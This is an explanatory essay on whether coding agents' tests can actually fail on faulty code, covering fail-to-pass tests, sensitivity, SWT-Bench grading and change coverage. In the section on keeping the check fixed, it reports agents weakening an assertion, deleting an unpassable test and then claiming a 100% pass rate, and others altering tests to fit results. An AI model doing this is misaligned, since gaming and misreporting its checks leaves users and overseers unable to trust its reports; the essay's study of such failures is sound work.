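# Could the check have failed? Testing whether a coding agent's verification can detect faults

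## What does it mean for a check to be able to fail?

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a code base, editing its files and running commands. People give it a task, often a bug report or a feature request, and it returns a patch, which consists of the lines it has added, removed or altered. Before returning the patch, the agent usually checks it, most often with a test. A test is a short program that calls the code with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected one. The comparison is called an assertion, for instance that a function returns 0 for a given order. A test passes if all its assertions hold, and fails if one does not or if the program crashes. Agents also check their work in looser ways, such as running a script and reading its output, and these count as checks too.

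When a coding agent reports that all tests pass, the value of that report depends on whether the tests would have failed if the patch were wrong. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, warns fellow scientists that unit tests confirm how a program behaves but "do not prove that incorrect code would fail", and that developers often assume they do. A programmer who writes the test first at least sees it fail before making it pass, but agents mostly skip that step. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied patches from 18 models and found that the agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few agents ever saw a test go from failing to passing. This leaves everyone else to judge tests "that we never saw fail", as Mark Seemann put it on the ploeh blog in February 2026.

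Passing tests can give an agent the same evidence whether its code is right or badly wrong. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent wrote a document service that correctly tied idempotency keys, the tokens that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, to the user. Its tests never checked this, and they all still passed when the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys to the session instead. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of agents that write engineering simulations, one agent's tests passed, but its solver then failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

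### One bug and four tests

A very small bug is enough to show how this happens. A shop charges a fee of 5 on small orders and waives it for orders of 10 or more items. The code waives it only above 10:

```
def fee(items):
    if items > 10:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The fix is to write `>=` in place of `>`. The two versions give different answers for exactly one order size, 10. Four tests that an agent might plausibly write come out like this:

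| Test | On the buggy code | On the fixed code | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(20)` should be 0 | passes | passes | weak |
| `fee(10)` should be 0 | fails | passes | fail-to-pass |
| `fee(10)` should be 5 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| any test with a misspelled import | fails | fails | invalid |

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) sort tests this way in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, but they call the table's "fail-to-pass" tests "fault-revealing". The sorting requires two runs and a reference fix, which is a change, usually a developer's, that the graders accept as correct. An agent halfway through a task has no reference fix, and on the buggy code alone, the weak test and the fault-enforcing test give the same result.

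A weak test can still be useful. `fee(20)` should be 0, and the test would catch code that never waived the fee, but both of these versions pass it.

The fault-enforcing test is worse, because it treats the buggy behavior as correct. An agent can easily write one by taking the expected answer from the code. In one case, Charoosaei and colleagues planted a fault in the scientific library SciPy that inverted the check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary default call raised an error. The generated test passed only if the call raised that error. Whoever later repairs such a fault will see the test fail and have to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong.

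The test with the misspelled import is only the simplest kind of invalid test. Of the 4,763 invalid tests that Charoosaei and colleagues counted, 5.2% failed to import or load. The rest ran normally and failed on both versions, as a test would if it asserted that `fee(10)` is 3. It is still useful to separate crashes from failed assertions, as Gao (2026) does in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* by recording an error that occurs before the test reaches its target as "unknown". In one of Gao's cases, an agent repairing pytest, a program for running tests, deleted a return value that pytest needs at startup. None of the chosen tests could begin, so their failure gave no information about the bug. Once Gao restored the return value, the tests ran, and the one for the requested fix failed.

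Automatic test generators commonly keep a test only if it passes on the current code. If that code is faulty, this filter discards fail-to-pass tests along with invalid ones, and every test it keeps is either weak or fault-enforcing. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests so they could count them. Even with those included, 8–17% of the tests that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote for faulty code enforced the fault, while 2.4–4.8% revealed it.

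### Sensitivity and false alarms

Each row of the table grades one test against one fault. Work can go wrong in many ways, though, so a useful measure has to be a rate. Counterfactual sensitivity, or sensitivity for short, is the probability that a check rejects the work given that the work is faulty. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, a rejection of correct work, and it has a rate of its own:

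- sensitivity: *s* = P(reject | faulty)
- false-alarm rate: *a* = P(reject | correct)

Suppose the shop's code could be wrong in three equally likely ways: it waives the fee only above 10, it never waives it, or it always does. The test that `fee(20)` is 0 rejects only the version that never waives the fee, so its sensitivity is one third. The test that `fee(10)` is 0 rejects two of the three versions but misses the one that always waives the fee. Together with a test that `fee(9)` is 5, it rejects all three. So a fail-to-pass test can still miss many faults. Sensitivity also depends on the assumed mix of faults. If agents made only the boundary mistake, the `fee(20)` test would have a sensitivity of zero.

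Gao found a test in Django, a Python web framework, that detects the original bug but misses a faulty fix. The bug was in a wrapper around an output stream: calling `flush()` on the wrapper did not flush the underlying stream. Django's test writes some text, flushes, writes again, and then asserts that the stream received a flush at some point. It fails on the old code and passes on the official fix. An agent running the model Qwen3-Coder added a flush to the *write* function, but calling `flush()` directly still did not reach the underlying stream. The test passed anyway because the writes had triggered a flush. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after a write and then called `flush()` alone, the patch failed.

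A check that rejects everything, like the one with the misspelled import, has a sensitivity of 1, so false alarms also need to be measured, which requires correct solutions that differ from one another. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs for judging solutions and added conditions the task never set. One such program treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. The agent had tested its program on good solutions, but all of them supplied the argument. Testing it on bad solutions would not have helped either, because a bad solution may violate both a real requirement and the invented one, which makes the rejection look justified.

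### What a pass is worth

With the two rates in hand, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a pass deserves. Take 1,000 patches of which 700 are correct. That share is realistic: the models that Goel and colleagues ran solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, as judged by the benchmark's task tests, which the agent does not see. Suppose too that the check never raises a false alarm, so that all 700 correct patches pass. Of the 300 faulty ones, the check rejects a share *s* and passes the rest:

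P(correct | pass) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − *s*))

If the sensitivity is 0, all 1,000 patches pass and confidence stays at 70%. At 10% sensitivity, the check removes 30 faulty patches, and 700 of the remaining 970 are correct, or about 72%. At 80%, it removes 240, and confidence rises to 700 in 760, or about 92%. For confidence to reach 99%, the check would have to catch nearly 98% of faulty patches.

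The value of a pass also depends on how often the check raises false alarms. If *a* is the false alarm rate and *s* is the rate at which the check detects faults, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − *a*) / (1 − *s*). When the two rates are equal, the factor is 1, and a pass is no evidence that the work is correct, however often the check fails. When *a* is higher than *s*, a pass is a reason to trust the work less. The fault-enforcing test in the shop is the extreme case, because of these two versions it passes only the one with the bug.

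Agents' own tests can reject faulty and correct work at nearly equal rates. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in successive stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. Of all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 52.7% of stages where the agent's last test run had passed. Of the 2,630 stages, 1,304 failed these hidden tests. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, but the work was correct in 45.2% of those. The published counts imply that the agents' last runs rejected about 15% of the faulty stages and about 13% of the correct ones.

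That number describes only the *last* run. An agent that sees a test fail usually repairs the code, and the faults it repairs this way are not among the 1,304. The tests may therefore have caught more faults along the way than the final result suggests, though the final result is what the agent reports to its user.

### Changing the code and keeping the check

Wang and colleagues could compute such rates because they had thousands of stages and hidden tests to grade them. A single patch gives only one result. To find out what the check would have done if the work had been different, we can replace the patch with a faulty version, run the same check again, and see whether it fails.

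The comparison is valid only if the check stays exactly the same, and agents sometimes change their checks. The agent in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) replaced a strict equality assertion with a condition that almost anything would satisfy. It also deleted a test it could not get to pass, then reported a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, agents changed the test, or their interpretation of its result, to accommodate a discrepancy in 30 of 249 failed submissions. In the shop example, changing the expected value of `fee(10)` from 0 to 5 makes the test pass without fixing the bug.

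*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether its checks can fail by keeping each check fixed and changing the code. Each check is a formal specification, and a verifier accepts only code that provably meets it. All 1,709 versions of the code from before the fix failed, as did 99.17% of about 25,000 copies with a small deliberate fault.

The word "sensitivity" comes from the philosophy of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), abridged from his 1981 book, Nozick sets conditions that a true belief must meet to count as knowledge. One is "If p were not true, S would not believe that p." Another is that if p were true, S would believe it. Let p be "the patch is correct" and let S be an agent that believes whatever its check shows. A check that would have passed even if the patch were wrong violates the first condition, and a check prone to false alarms violates the second. (Becker and Black trace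 versions of the idea further back, to Dretske in 1971 and Goldman in 1976.) Nozick also saw that the method of forming the belief must be held fixed. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows it, even if the family would have lied to her had he been ill, because believing the family is a different method from looking at him.

Nozick's condition is either met or not, whereas the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo treats severity of testing as a matter of degree. According to Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. Mayo (2025) defines severity, roughly, as the probability that the test would have found the flaw if, and only if, there was one. She also distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one, which matters for the arithmetic above. If 95% of an agent's patches are correct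 and its check can never fail, we can be 95% confident in each patch that passes, but only because of the agent's record, since the check has tested nothing.

The remaining step is to choose the faulty versions. Nozick's condition covers only the nearest situations in which the belief is false, which for code suggests mistakes somebody might really have made. The code before the fix is one such version. It is always available, and testing it takes one extra run of the check. A proxy that takes less work leaves the code unchanged and records only whether the check executes the changed lines, since a check that never runs a line cannot detect a fault in it. However, the `fee(20)` test runs the changed line and still misses the bug. The most thorough method is mutation testing, which plants many small faults, such as `==` where the fixed code has `>=`, and counts how many the check rejects.

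## Does the check fail on the code before the fix?

The handiest faulty version of a bug fix is the old code, and a new test for the bug should fail on it. Checking this takes five steps:

1. Save the new test where the next step will not delete it.
2. Restore the program files to their state before the fix, and leave the test alone.
3. Run the test. It should fail.
4. Put the fix back.
5. Run the test again. It should pass.

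Of the shop's four tests, only the one asserting that `fee(10)` is 0 gets through every step. Step 3 eliminates the weak test and the fault-enforcing test, and step 5 eliminates the test with the misspelled import.

The procedure also works long after the fix if the project has kept its history. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) applies it to three collections of tests. A script checks out the commit that introduced a test, confirms that the test passes, replaces the changed program files with their versions from the previous commit, and runs the test again. Some tests still passed, nearly always because they ran the old code but their assertions held for both the old and new behavior, as with `fee(20)`, or because they took a different path through the logic from the one the commit had changed.

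This rule long predates coding agents. In test-driven development, which Kent Beck popularized around 2000, the programmer writes a test first, watches it fail, and only then writes the code to make it pass. An agent that writes its tests after the fix can still see whether they fail by restoring the old code and running them. But it loses the other benefit of writing tests first, which is that the programmer can't copy the expected answer from a solution that doesn't exist yet.

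### How SWT-Bench grades a test

Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) built the standard benchmark for this skill, *SWT-Bench*. They noticed that any benchmark for fixing bugs can also evaluate test writing if a trusted fix is used to grade the agent's tests, instead of trusted tests to grade its fix. The agent receives the issue (the user's bug report) and the old code, and has to write tests that reproduce the bug.

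In their notation, *R* is the old code, *X* is the reference fix, and *R* ∘ *X* is the code with the fix applied. Running a test *s* on a version of the code gives P for a pass or F for a failure, so two runs sort every test into one of four classes:

| Class | On *R* | On *R* ∘ *X* | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| F→P | fails | passes | fail-to-pass |
| P→P | passes | passes | weak |
| P→F | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
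| F→F | fails | fails | invalid |

A cross stands for either result, so F→× means any test that fails on the old code. An agent usually submits several tests at once. The set *T* succeeds if at least one of its tests is F→P and none fails after the fix:

there is an *s* in *T* with exec(*s*, *R*) = F, and every *s* in *T* has exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = P

The rule tolerates P→P tests, and rightly so, since a weak test such as `fee(9)` is 5 can still catch a botched fix.

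The ban on tests that fail after the fix rules out false alarms, and it lowers agents' success rates considerably. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, September 2026) extended the benchmark to eight programming languages. Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 79.4% of the tasks but succeeded on only 65.3%. On the other 14%, it reproduced the bug but also wrote a test that failed on the correct code.

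SWT-Bench takes its tasks from SWE-bench, which started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench kept the 2,294 that had been merged, resolved an issue, and came with at least one fail-to-pass test. SWT-Bench dropped 311 of these because some of the developers' own tests failed even on the fixed code, often due to timeouts or random server errors. Most of its experiments used a subset of 276 tasks called SWT-Bench Lite.

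### The half that an agent can check alone

An agent in the middle of a task has the old code, so it can carry out steps 1 to 3, but it lacks the reference fix needed for step 5.

How much an initial failure tells you on its own depends on the agent. In 2024, the best agent on SWT-Bench Lite produced an initially failing test for 46.4% of the tasks but a fail-to-pass test for only 19.2%. It had therefore reproduced the bug in about 41% of the tasks where its test failed on the old code. For Claude Opus 5 on Multi-SWT-Bench, the figures are 89.1% and 79.4%, which gives a share of about 89%. The tasks differ, but an initial failure now seems to be fairly good evidence that the agent has reproduced the bug.

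The agent's own patch is the obvious substitute for the reference fix, but it can mislead badly. Suppose an agent misreads the shop's issue and decides that orders of 10 should pay a reduced fee of 3. It writes a test that `fee(10)` is 3, then a patch that returns 3. The test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code, as a correct test would, even though both the test and the patch are wrong.

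The same problem comes up when an agent writes tests for someone else's pull request. *ADAPT* (2026) gives the agent a tool that runs each new test on the code before and after the pull request and returns the result and raw output of both runs. The agent can then see whether a test failed on an assertion or an import error. But the code after the pull request is what is under review, so a pass on it shows only that the test matches what that code does.

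*DPIAgent* (2026) uses several patches so that it depends less on any one of them. The system rewrites the issue in five styles and writes tests for the original and each rewrite, giving six candidates. A separate agent writes three patches to stand in for the missing reference fix. The system keeps the candidates that fail on the original code and pass with at least one patch, then picks the one that passes with the most patches. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.2% with GPT-5, and from 74.3% to 82.3% with the smaller GPT-5-Mini. With Claude Opus 4.5 the gain was only 2.4 points, although at least one of the six candidates was right for 89% of the tasks. The vote can still pick a wrong candidate if all three patches are based on the same misunderstanding.

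### What counts as a clean failure

A test can fail on the old code for reasons unrelated to the bug. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent writes the test and another repairs the code, and they needed an automatic way to decide which failures to accept. They call a failure clean if the test ran properly and the program's behavior made it fail, as with a failed assertion or a crash inside the program. The result is inconclusive if there is a missing dependency, a timeout, a test that the runner cannot find or a patch that does not apply.

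The distinction depends on what caused the error, so a script cannot just read the exit code (the number a command returns to report success or failure). One of their cases concerns how Django combines search conditions with "exclusive or". The first repair caused endless recursion, which crashed the test. That was a genuine failure because the repair was at fault. When they later ran the same test on the reference fix, it passed, but the cleanup command that followed returned an error code. A script that checked only the exit code would have recorded this pass as a failure.

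Their system also rejects any command that runs a whole file or directory of tests, because the failure might come from some other test. The test-writing agent must name each new test exactly, and it gets up to five attempts to produce a clean failure.

Agents' tests can fail for many reasons unrelated to the bug. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, classified 435 unsuccessful attempts by two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. In one, pytest stopped before running any tests because it did not recognize a command-line option. In another, the runner looked for a file called `reproduction.py` that did not exist. A script can easily catch failures like these.

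Other failures need closer reading to see that they have the wrong cause. One Django issue reported that a command for loading data crashed when a table's name was also a keyword of the database language. The agent's test crashed too, but only because it had never created the table. Much as in the bug report, the database raised an error while the program was running, so only the text of the error shows the mistake. An older system called LIBRO automates this comparison by generating several tests, running them all, and preferring the one whose error most resembles the issue. In the experiments of Mündler and colleagues, LIBRO succeeded on 14.1% of the tasks. A single attempt succeeded on 9.4%, and a perfect choice among five such tests would have succeeded on 20.3%, so matching the error message achieved a bit less than half of the possible gain.

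Even a clean failure on the right line of code may rest on a wrong expectation. Tao and colleagues tell their test-writing agent that a clean failure is "necessary but not sufficient", since it proves only that the old code does not satisfy the assertion. The agent must also write down what behavior it is testing, what in the issue or the documentation supports this, and which other readings it considered. It should assert an exact value or message only if the issue, the documentation or an existing test specifies one. The system checks that the agent has supplied this information but cannot judge whether it is true.

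That last instruction is meant to prevent tests that check the right behavior but are too strict about details. In an example Filippelli and colleagues give from xarray, a library for labeled data, the test expected a pair of names in one order and the program returned them in the other. Tests like this count as unsuccessful because the reference fix is only one possible correct solution, and the agent has to guess some of its arbitrary details.

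### New features, refactorings and unreliable tests

Step 3 is nearly useless for a feature request. Say the shop wants a new function, `express_fee`, that charges 8 for fast delivery. On the old code, a test that expects `express_fee(3)` to return 8 fails because the function does not exist. A test that expects 80 fails for the same reason, and so does a test that calls the function and asserts nothing. Step 5 removes the test that expects 80. The test with no assertion passes on the new code, so it counts as fail-to-pass even though it would pass whatever fee the function returned.

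In compiled languages, one reference to a missing function can stop a whole test file from compiling, so all its tests fail, including those unrelated to the change. Benchmark data may show this effect. Kusama and colleagues report that an average Python task has 3.9 developer tests, of which 2.2 go from failing to passing. For Rust it is 75.8 of 76.1, and for C++ it is all 18.2. If compilation failures partly explain the difference, many of these tests were labeled fail-to-pass only because their file did not compile before the fix.

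One remedy is to add a stub to the old code, a function with the right name that returns a plausible wrong answer. If `express_fee` exists and returns the ordinary fee of 5, the test that expects 8 fails on its assertion and the empty test passes. But the tests then no longer run on the original code, and which tests look good depends on the wrong answer someone chose for the stub.

The criterion is wrong for a refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, because good tests should pass both before and after. If a test fails on the old code, either the behavior has changed or the test depends on an internal name that the refactoring introduced. An agent told to produce a fail-to-pass test for a refactoring that preserves behavior could only write one that depends on such a name, and that test will break at the next reorganization. SWT-Bench excludes refactorings by requiring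 every task to have a fail-to-pass test from the developers, so its success rates do not apply to them.

Unreliable tests can meet the criterion by luck. Suppose a test fails at random with probability *q*, whatever the code. The chance that it fails before the fix and passes after it is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 9% if *q* is 10% and 25% if *q* is 50%. Requiring the 10% test to fail three times on the old code and pass three times on the new code lowers that chance from 9% to below 0.1%.

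### Reverting the fix one block at a time

Restoring all the old code at once shows that a test notices the absence of the whole fix. It does not show that the test would notice if a part were missing. Suppose the shop's website also displays a banner on orders that ship free, and the same mistake was in both places:

```
def fee(items):
    if items >= 10:              # block 1, formerly > 10
        return 0
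    return 5

def banner(items):
    if items >= 10:              # block 2, formerly > 10
        return "Free delivery"
    return ""
```

The test that `fee(10)` is 0 is fail-to-pass for this fix. It fails, as it should, if we put back only the old version of block 1, but it still passes if we put back only the old version of block 2. So an agent that had forgotten the banner would also have seen the test pass.

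Goel and colleagues ran this procedure on thousands of patches to find superfluous code. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, then restored the old version of one block at a time and ran the tests. Their example is a function, `parse_date`, that should return nothing when it receives an empty string but raises an error instead. The agent's patch has four blocks: the fix, a type check, a renamed variable and a line that writes to a log. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the method marks the other three blocks as unneeded.

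If the tests still pass after a block of code is removed, the block may be superfluous or merely untested. Developers' patches suggest that the second is common. The benchmark's task tests failed to detect the removal of 434 out of 1,317 blocks that developers had written. Goel and colleagues had a model write small scripts that called the code with and without the block, and ran them for 432 of the 434. In 363 cases the program behaved differently, so most of these blocks affected behavior that the tests did not check.

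They also tried the procedure with the agents' own tests on 2,495 patches, permanently deleting each block of code if those tests still passed without it. This removed 997 of 5,060 blocks. About 60% of the removed blocks were needed, judging by the task tests and by comparison with the developer's fix. After the deletions, 13.4% of the patches no longer solved their task, although the agents' own tests still passed on all of them. Adding the project's existing tests reduced that share only to 10.9%.

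The finer version also has limits. If two blocks each guard against the same error, removing only one does not change the test results, so both look unneeded. Removing a block can also leave code that does not parse. Goel and colleagues count such a block as needed, which makes sense for judging whether the patch can do without it. But the resulting failure is weak evidence about the tests, because any test would fail on a program that cannot run. Half of the developers' patches contain just one block, so for those the finer version is the same as the original.

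### Success rates in 2024 and 2026

The best agent in the 2024 experiments was SWE-agent, running the model GPT-4 with an explicit instruction to execute its tests before submitting them. It succeeded on 18.5% of the tasks, compared with 15.9% without the instruction. Success has since become much more common:

| Date | Benchmark | Model, and agent where named | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SWT-Bench Lite (276 Python tasks) | GPT-4 in SWE-agent | 18.5% |
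| August 2026 | SWT-Bench Verified (433 Python tasks) | GPT-5 in DPIAgent, without test selection | 81.8% |
| September 2026 | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% |
| | | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.4% |
| | | Codex-5.3 | 61.0% |
| | | Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% |
| September 2026 | Multi-SWT-Bench Lite (340 tasks, eight languages) | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 65.3% |
| | | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 56.5% |

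Tao and colleagues measured the four rates on SWE-bench Verified before giving any of these models special training in writing tests.

These rows do not show a single trend, because the tasks, retry rules and languages differ. SWT-Bench Verified is SWE-bench Verified without 67 tasks that, according to *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), have no developer test suited to this kind of grading. Tao and colleagues let the model resubmit up to five times until it had a clean failure, while the other protocols have no such step. The lower rates for the newest models mostly reflect harder languages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python tasks in Multi-SWT-Bench but only 52.5% of the C++ tasks. All 12 combinations of model and agent that Kusama and colleagues tried did better on Python than overall, so the Python benchmarks probably overstate how well models and agents do across languages.

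The software around the model matters about as much as the model. On Multi-SWT-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 11.8% of the tasks in one agent, MSWE-agent, and on 55.3% in another, MOpenHands. In *DPIAgent*'s experiments, GPT-5's results ranged from 34.9% in Aider, an open-source coding tool, to 81.8% in the paper's own design.

That design makes the agent understand the bug before it writes any test. In the first phase, the agent can search and read the code but has no tool for editing tests. To leave this phase, it must write down where the bug is, what causes it, how to trigger it and what the test should assert. It then loses the search tools and gets tools for editing and running tests. When the researchers merged the two phases, the success rate with Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 79.0% to 69.1%, and the agent began editing tests from its first steps.

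At least in 2024, a coding agent that could fix a bug often could not write a test that reproduced it. On SWT-Bench Lite, SWE-agent wrote successful tests for 44 tasks and successful fixes for 50, but it did both for only 7 tasks, close to the 8 or so expected by chance.

Some of the progress since then could come from memorization. The issues in these Python benchmarks are public and several years old, so recent models may have seen the developers' fixes and tests in training. Mündler and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing GPT-4's performance on issues from before and after the end of its training data. It did slightly worse on the newer issues, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

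## Does the check run the lines that were changed?

Coverage tools record which lines of a program its tests run, without anyone restoring old code or planting faults. Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they take, and each `if` has two. The call `fee(20)` runs the condition and `return 0` but not `return 5`, so it covers two of the three lines in the function's body and one of its two branches. The measures differ more when an `if` has no `else`, because a test that makes the condition true runs every line but never takes the branch that skips the block.

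Neither figure is very informative about a small change when it is measured over a whole program. The average project in SWT-Bench has over 300,000 lines, so a four-line fix could go untested without noticeably changing the total. High coverage of the code being changed is not much more informative. Mündler and colleagues report that the projects' existing tests ran about 70% of the lines in the code to be patched, yet almost none of those tests were fail-to-pass.

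### Counting only the changed lines

Their own measure, change coverage, considers only lines that the reference fix removes or adds. Removed lines exist only in the old code and added lines only in the new, so the tests have to be run on both versions. A modified line counts once as removed and once as added. A line counts as executable only if the project's old tests or the developer's new ones run it, which excludes documentation and other lines that cannot run. The old tests already run many of the changed lines, so the agent gets credit for a line only if its tests increase the number of times the line runs.

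In symbols, let *D* be the executable lines that the fix deletes, *A* those it adds, *O* the old tests and *T* the agent's tests. Write n(*S*, *V*, *l*) for the number of times that the tests *S* run line *l* on version *V* of the code. With *R* for the old code and *R* ∘ *X* for the fixed code, as before:

- *d* = the number of lines *l* in *D* for which n(*O* ∪ *T*, *R*, *l*) > n(*O*, *R*, *l*)
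- *e* = the number of lines *l* in *A* for which n(*O* ∪ *T*, *R* ∘ *X*, *l*) > n(*O*, *R* ∘ *X*, *l*)
- change coverage = (*d* + *e*) / (|*D*| + |*A*|)

*DPIAgent* describes the measure as excluding lines that the old tests already covered, but the formula counts such a line if the new tests run it again.

The shop's two-block fix makes a convenient case, because it replaces one line in `fee` and one in `banner`, which gives four changed lines. Suppose the old tests call `fee(3)` and `banner(3)` once each, and the agent adds the test that `fee(10)` is 0:

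| Changed line | Code version | Runs, old tests | Runs, with new test | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if items > 10` in `fee` | old | 1 | 2 | yes |
| `if items > 10` in `banner` | old | 1 | 1 | no |
| `if items >= 10` in `fee` | fixed | 1 | 2 | yes |
| `if items >= 10` in `banner` | fixed | 1 | 1 | no |

The new test runs two of the four changed lines, so change coverage is 50%. The two uncovered lines show that it doesn't test the banner. Reverting one block at a time exposed the same gap but took more work.

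But the weak test, which asserts that `fee(20)` is 0, also gets 50%, as does the fault-enforcing test, which asserts that `fee(10)` is 5. A weak test can also score higher than one that detects a bug. For example, a test that asserts first that `fee(10)` is 0 and then that `banner(10)` is "Free delivery" scores 75%, because on the old code the first assertion fails and ends the test before the old line in `banner` runs. If both 10s are changed to 20s, the test passes on both versions and misses both bugs, but scores 100%.

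### Crediting coverage only when the test reproduces the bug

One remedy is to give a test no credit for coverage unless it is fail-to-pass. Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024), in *TDD-Bench Verified*, a benchmark of 449 Python tasks much like SWT-Bench, multiply two factors for each task:

score = fail-to-pass × coverage of the changed lines

The first factor is either 0 or 1, and the second is a fraction from 0 to 1. The benchmark runs only the new tests, so nothing has to be subtracted from the coverage. In the shop example, the test that calls `fee(10)` and `banner(10)` still scores 0.75, while the test that uses 20 instead drops from 1 to 0.

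Giving credit for coverage only when the tests reproduce the bug can change which agent looks better. In *DPIAgent*'s experiments with GPT-5-Mini, SWE-agent's tests covered 80% of the changed lines on average, compared with 76% for the paper's own design. When only reproduced bugs counted, SWE-agent's average fell to 54% and the paper's design fell to 62%.

Tests that succeed tend to cover more of the changed code. On SWT-Bench Lite, the best agent of 2024 had a change coverage of 69.4% on the tasks where it succeeded and 18.0% on the rest. The first figure is close to the practical ceiling, since the developers' own tests averaged 72.0%. The second is low partly because the agent's submission could not be applied to the code on 14.5% of all tasks, so its tests never ran and covered nothing. Part of the gap is therefore between working tests and broken ones, which can also be told apart from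 the output. Ahmed and colleagues, using their own coverage measure, found a smaller gap, with coverage above 90% for fail-to-pass tests and under 60% for the others. A test that does not reproduce the bug can still run much of the changed code.

In a side experiment by Mündler and colleagues, two sets of tests differed in change coverage but had the same success rate. GPT-4 wrote tests for 172 tasks, and was sometimes shown a candidate fix and the files it changed. With the reference fix, change coverage rose from 12.5% to 18.4% and the success rate from 8.1% to 10.5%. With an incorrect fix, coverage reached only 13.2%, but the success rate was again 10.5%. Seeing the right lines helped the model run them, but apparently didn't help it work out what they should do.

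### From a fault to a failed test

Testing theory explains why running a line is not enough. A fault makes a test fail only if four conditions hold, which Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of lecture slides, calls reachability, infection, propagation and revealability:

1. The test reaches the fault, meaning that it runs the faulty code.
2. Running it corrupts the program's state, for instance by giving a variable or a condition the wrong value.
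3. The error carries through to the output or the final state.
4. The test observes the part that is wrong.

Coverage establishes only the first condition, that the test reaches the faulty code. The call `fee(20)` reaches the faulty comparison, but 20 satisfies both `> 10` and `>= 10`, so the fault has no effect that a test could detect. With `fee(10)`, the comparison is false when it should be true, and the function returns a wrong fee of 5. A test that makes this call but asserts nothing still passes. The fault-enforcing test does check the fee, but it passes too because its expected value is also wrong.

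An error in a program's internal state can also leave the output correct. In an example from the slides, a function counts the zeros in a list but starts at the second entry. On the list 4, 6, 0, its position counter is wrong from the first step, but it still returns the correct count of 1 because the skipped entry is not a zero. On 0, 4, 6, it skips the only zero and returns 0 instead of 1.

Tests often execute a fault and still pass. In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) planted 43,577 small faults in ten Java projects and analyzed 1.1 million test runs, all of which executed the planted fault. They compared the program's state with that of the unaltered program when the faulty method finished and again at the end of the test. Depending on the project, the fault had corrupted the state in 64.3–94.1% of the runs, but only 22.0–67.2% of the runs failed.

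In the worst project, jline-reader, the test code had access to a wrong value in about 75% of the runs, but only 22.0% of the runs failed. Those tests mostly met the first three conditions but not the last. In the paper's example, a test for a subscription service charges an account for one month and checks the money left in the wallet. The fault changes whether the membership is active, which the test doesn't check.

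These rates are for single runs, and one test may catch a fault that another misses. A mature project has many tests that run the same line. If an agent has written only one or two tests for its patch, the single-run rate is more relevant to those new tests.

### Does higher coverage mean better fault detection?

Even if coverage guarantees only the first condition, it might still predict the others, since people who test more of the code may also test it more carefully. The best-known study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), casts doubt on coverage as a predictor. It drew 31,000 random sets of tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the suites of five large Java programs, and measured each set's coverage and the share of planted faults it detected.

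Across test sets of all sizes, coverage and fault detection were closely correlated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger sets naturally cover more code and detect more faults. Among sets of equal size, the correlation always dropped, usually to a low or moderate level. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero.

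They also measured the share of faults the tests detected, counting only faults on lines the tests ran. This is closer to what a user of a coding agent wants to know, which is whether a test that runs the changed line would detect a mistake there. The correlation between this share and coverage was generally low once the size of the test set was fixed. For one database program it was negative even when size was ignored (−0.35), because the sets with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code and caught few of the faults in it. Stricter kinds of coverage did not help, since branch coverage and a criterion related to the one US aviation rules require for the most critical software ranked the sets almost exactly as line coverage did.

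*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared over 200 Java projects, each with its own test suite, and found that line coverage was a very good predictor of the share of planted faults a suite detected, with an R² of 0.94 and a τ of 0.82. Suite size added little to the prediction. The R² is somewhat inflated because the study forced the fitted line through the origin, but this does not affect the τ. For automatically generated suites, the R² was 0.72 and the τ was 0.54.

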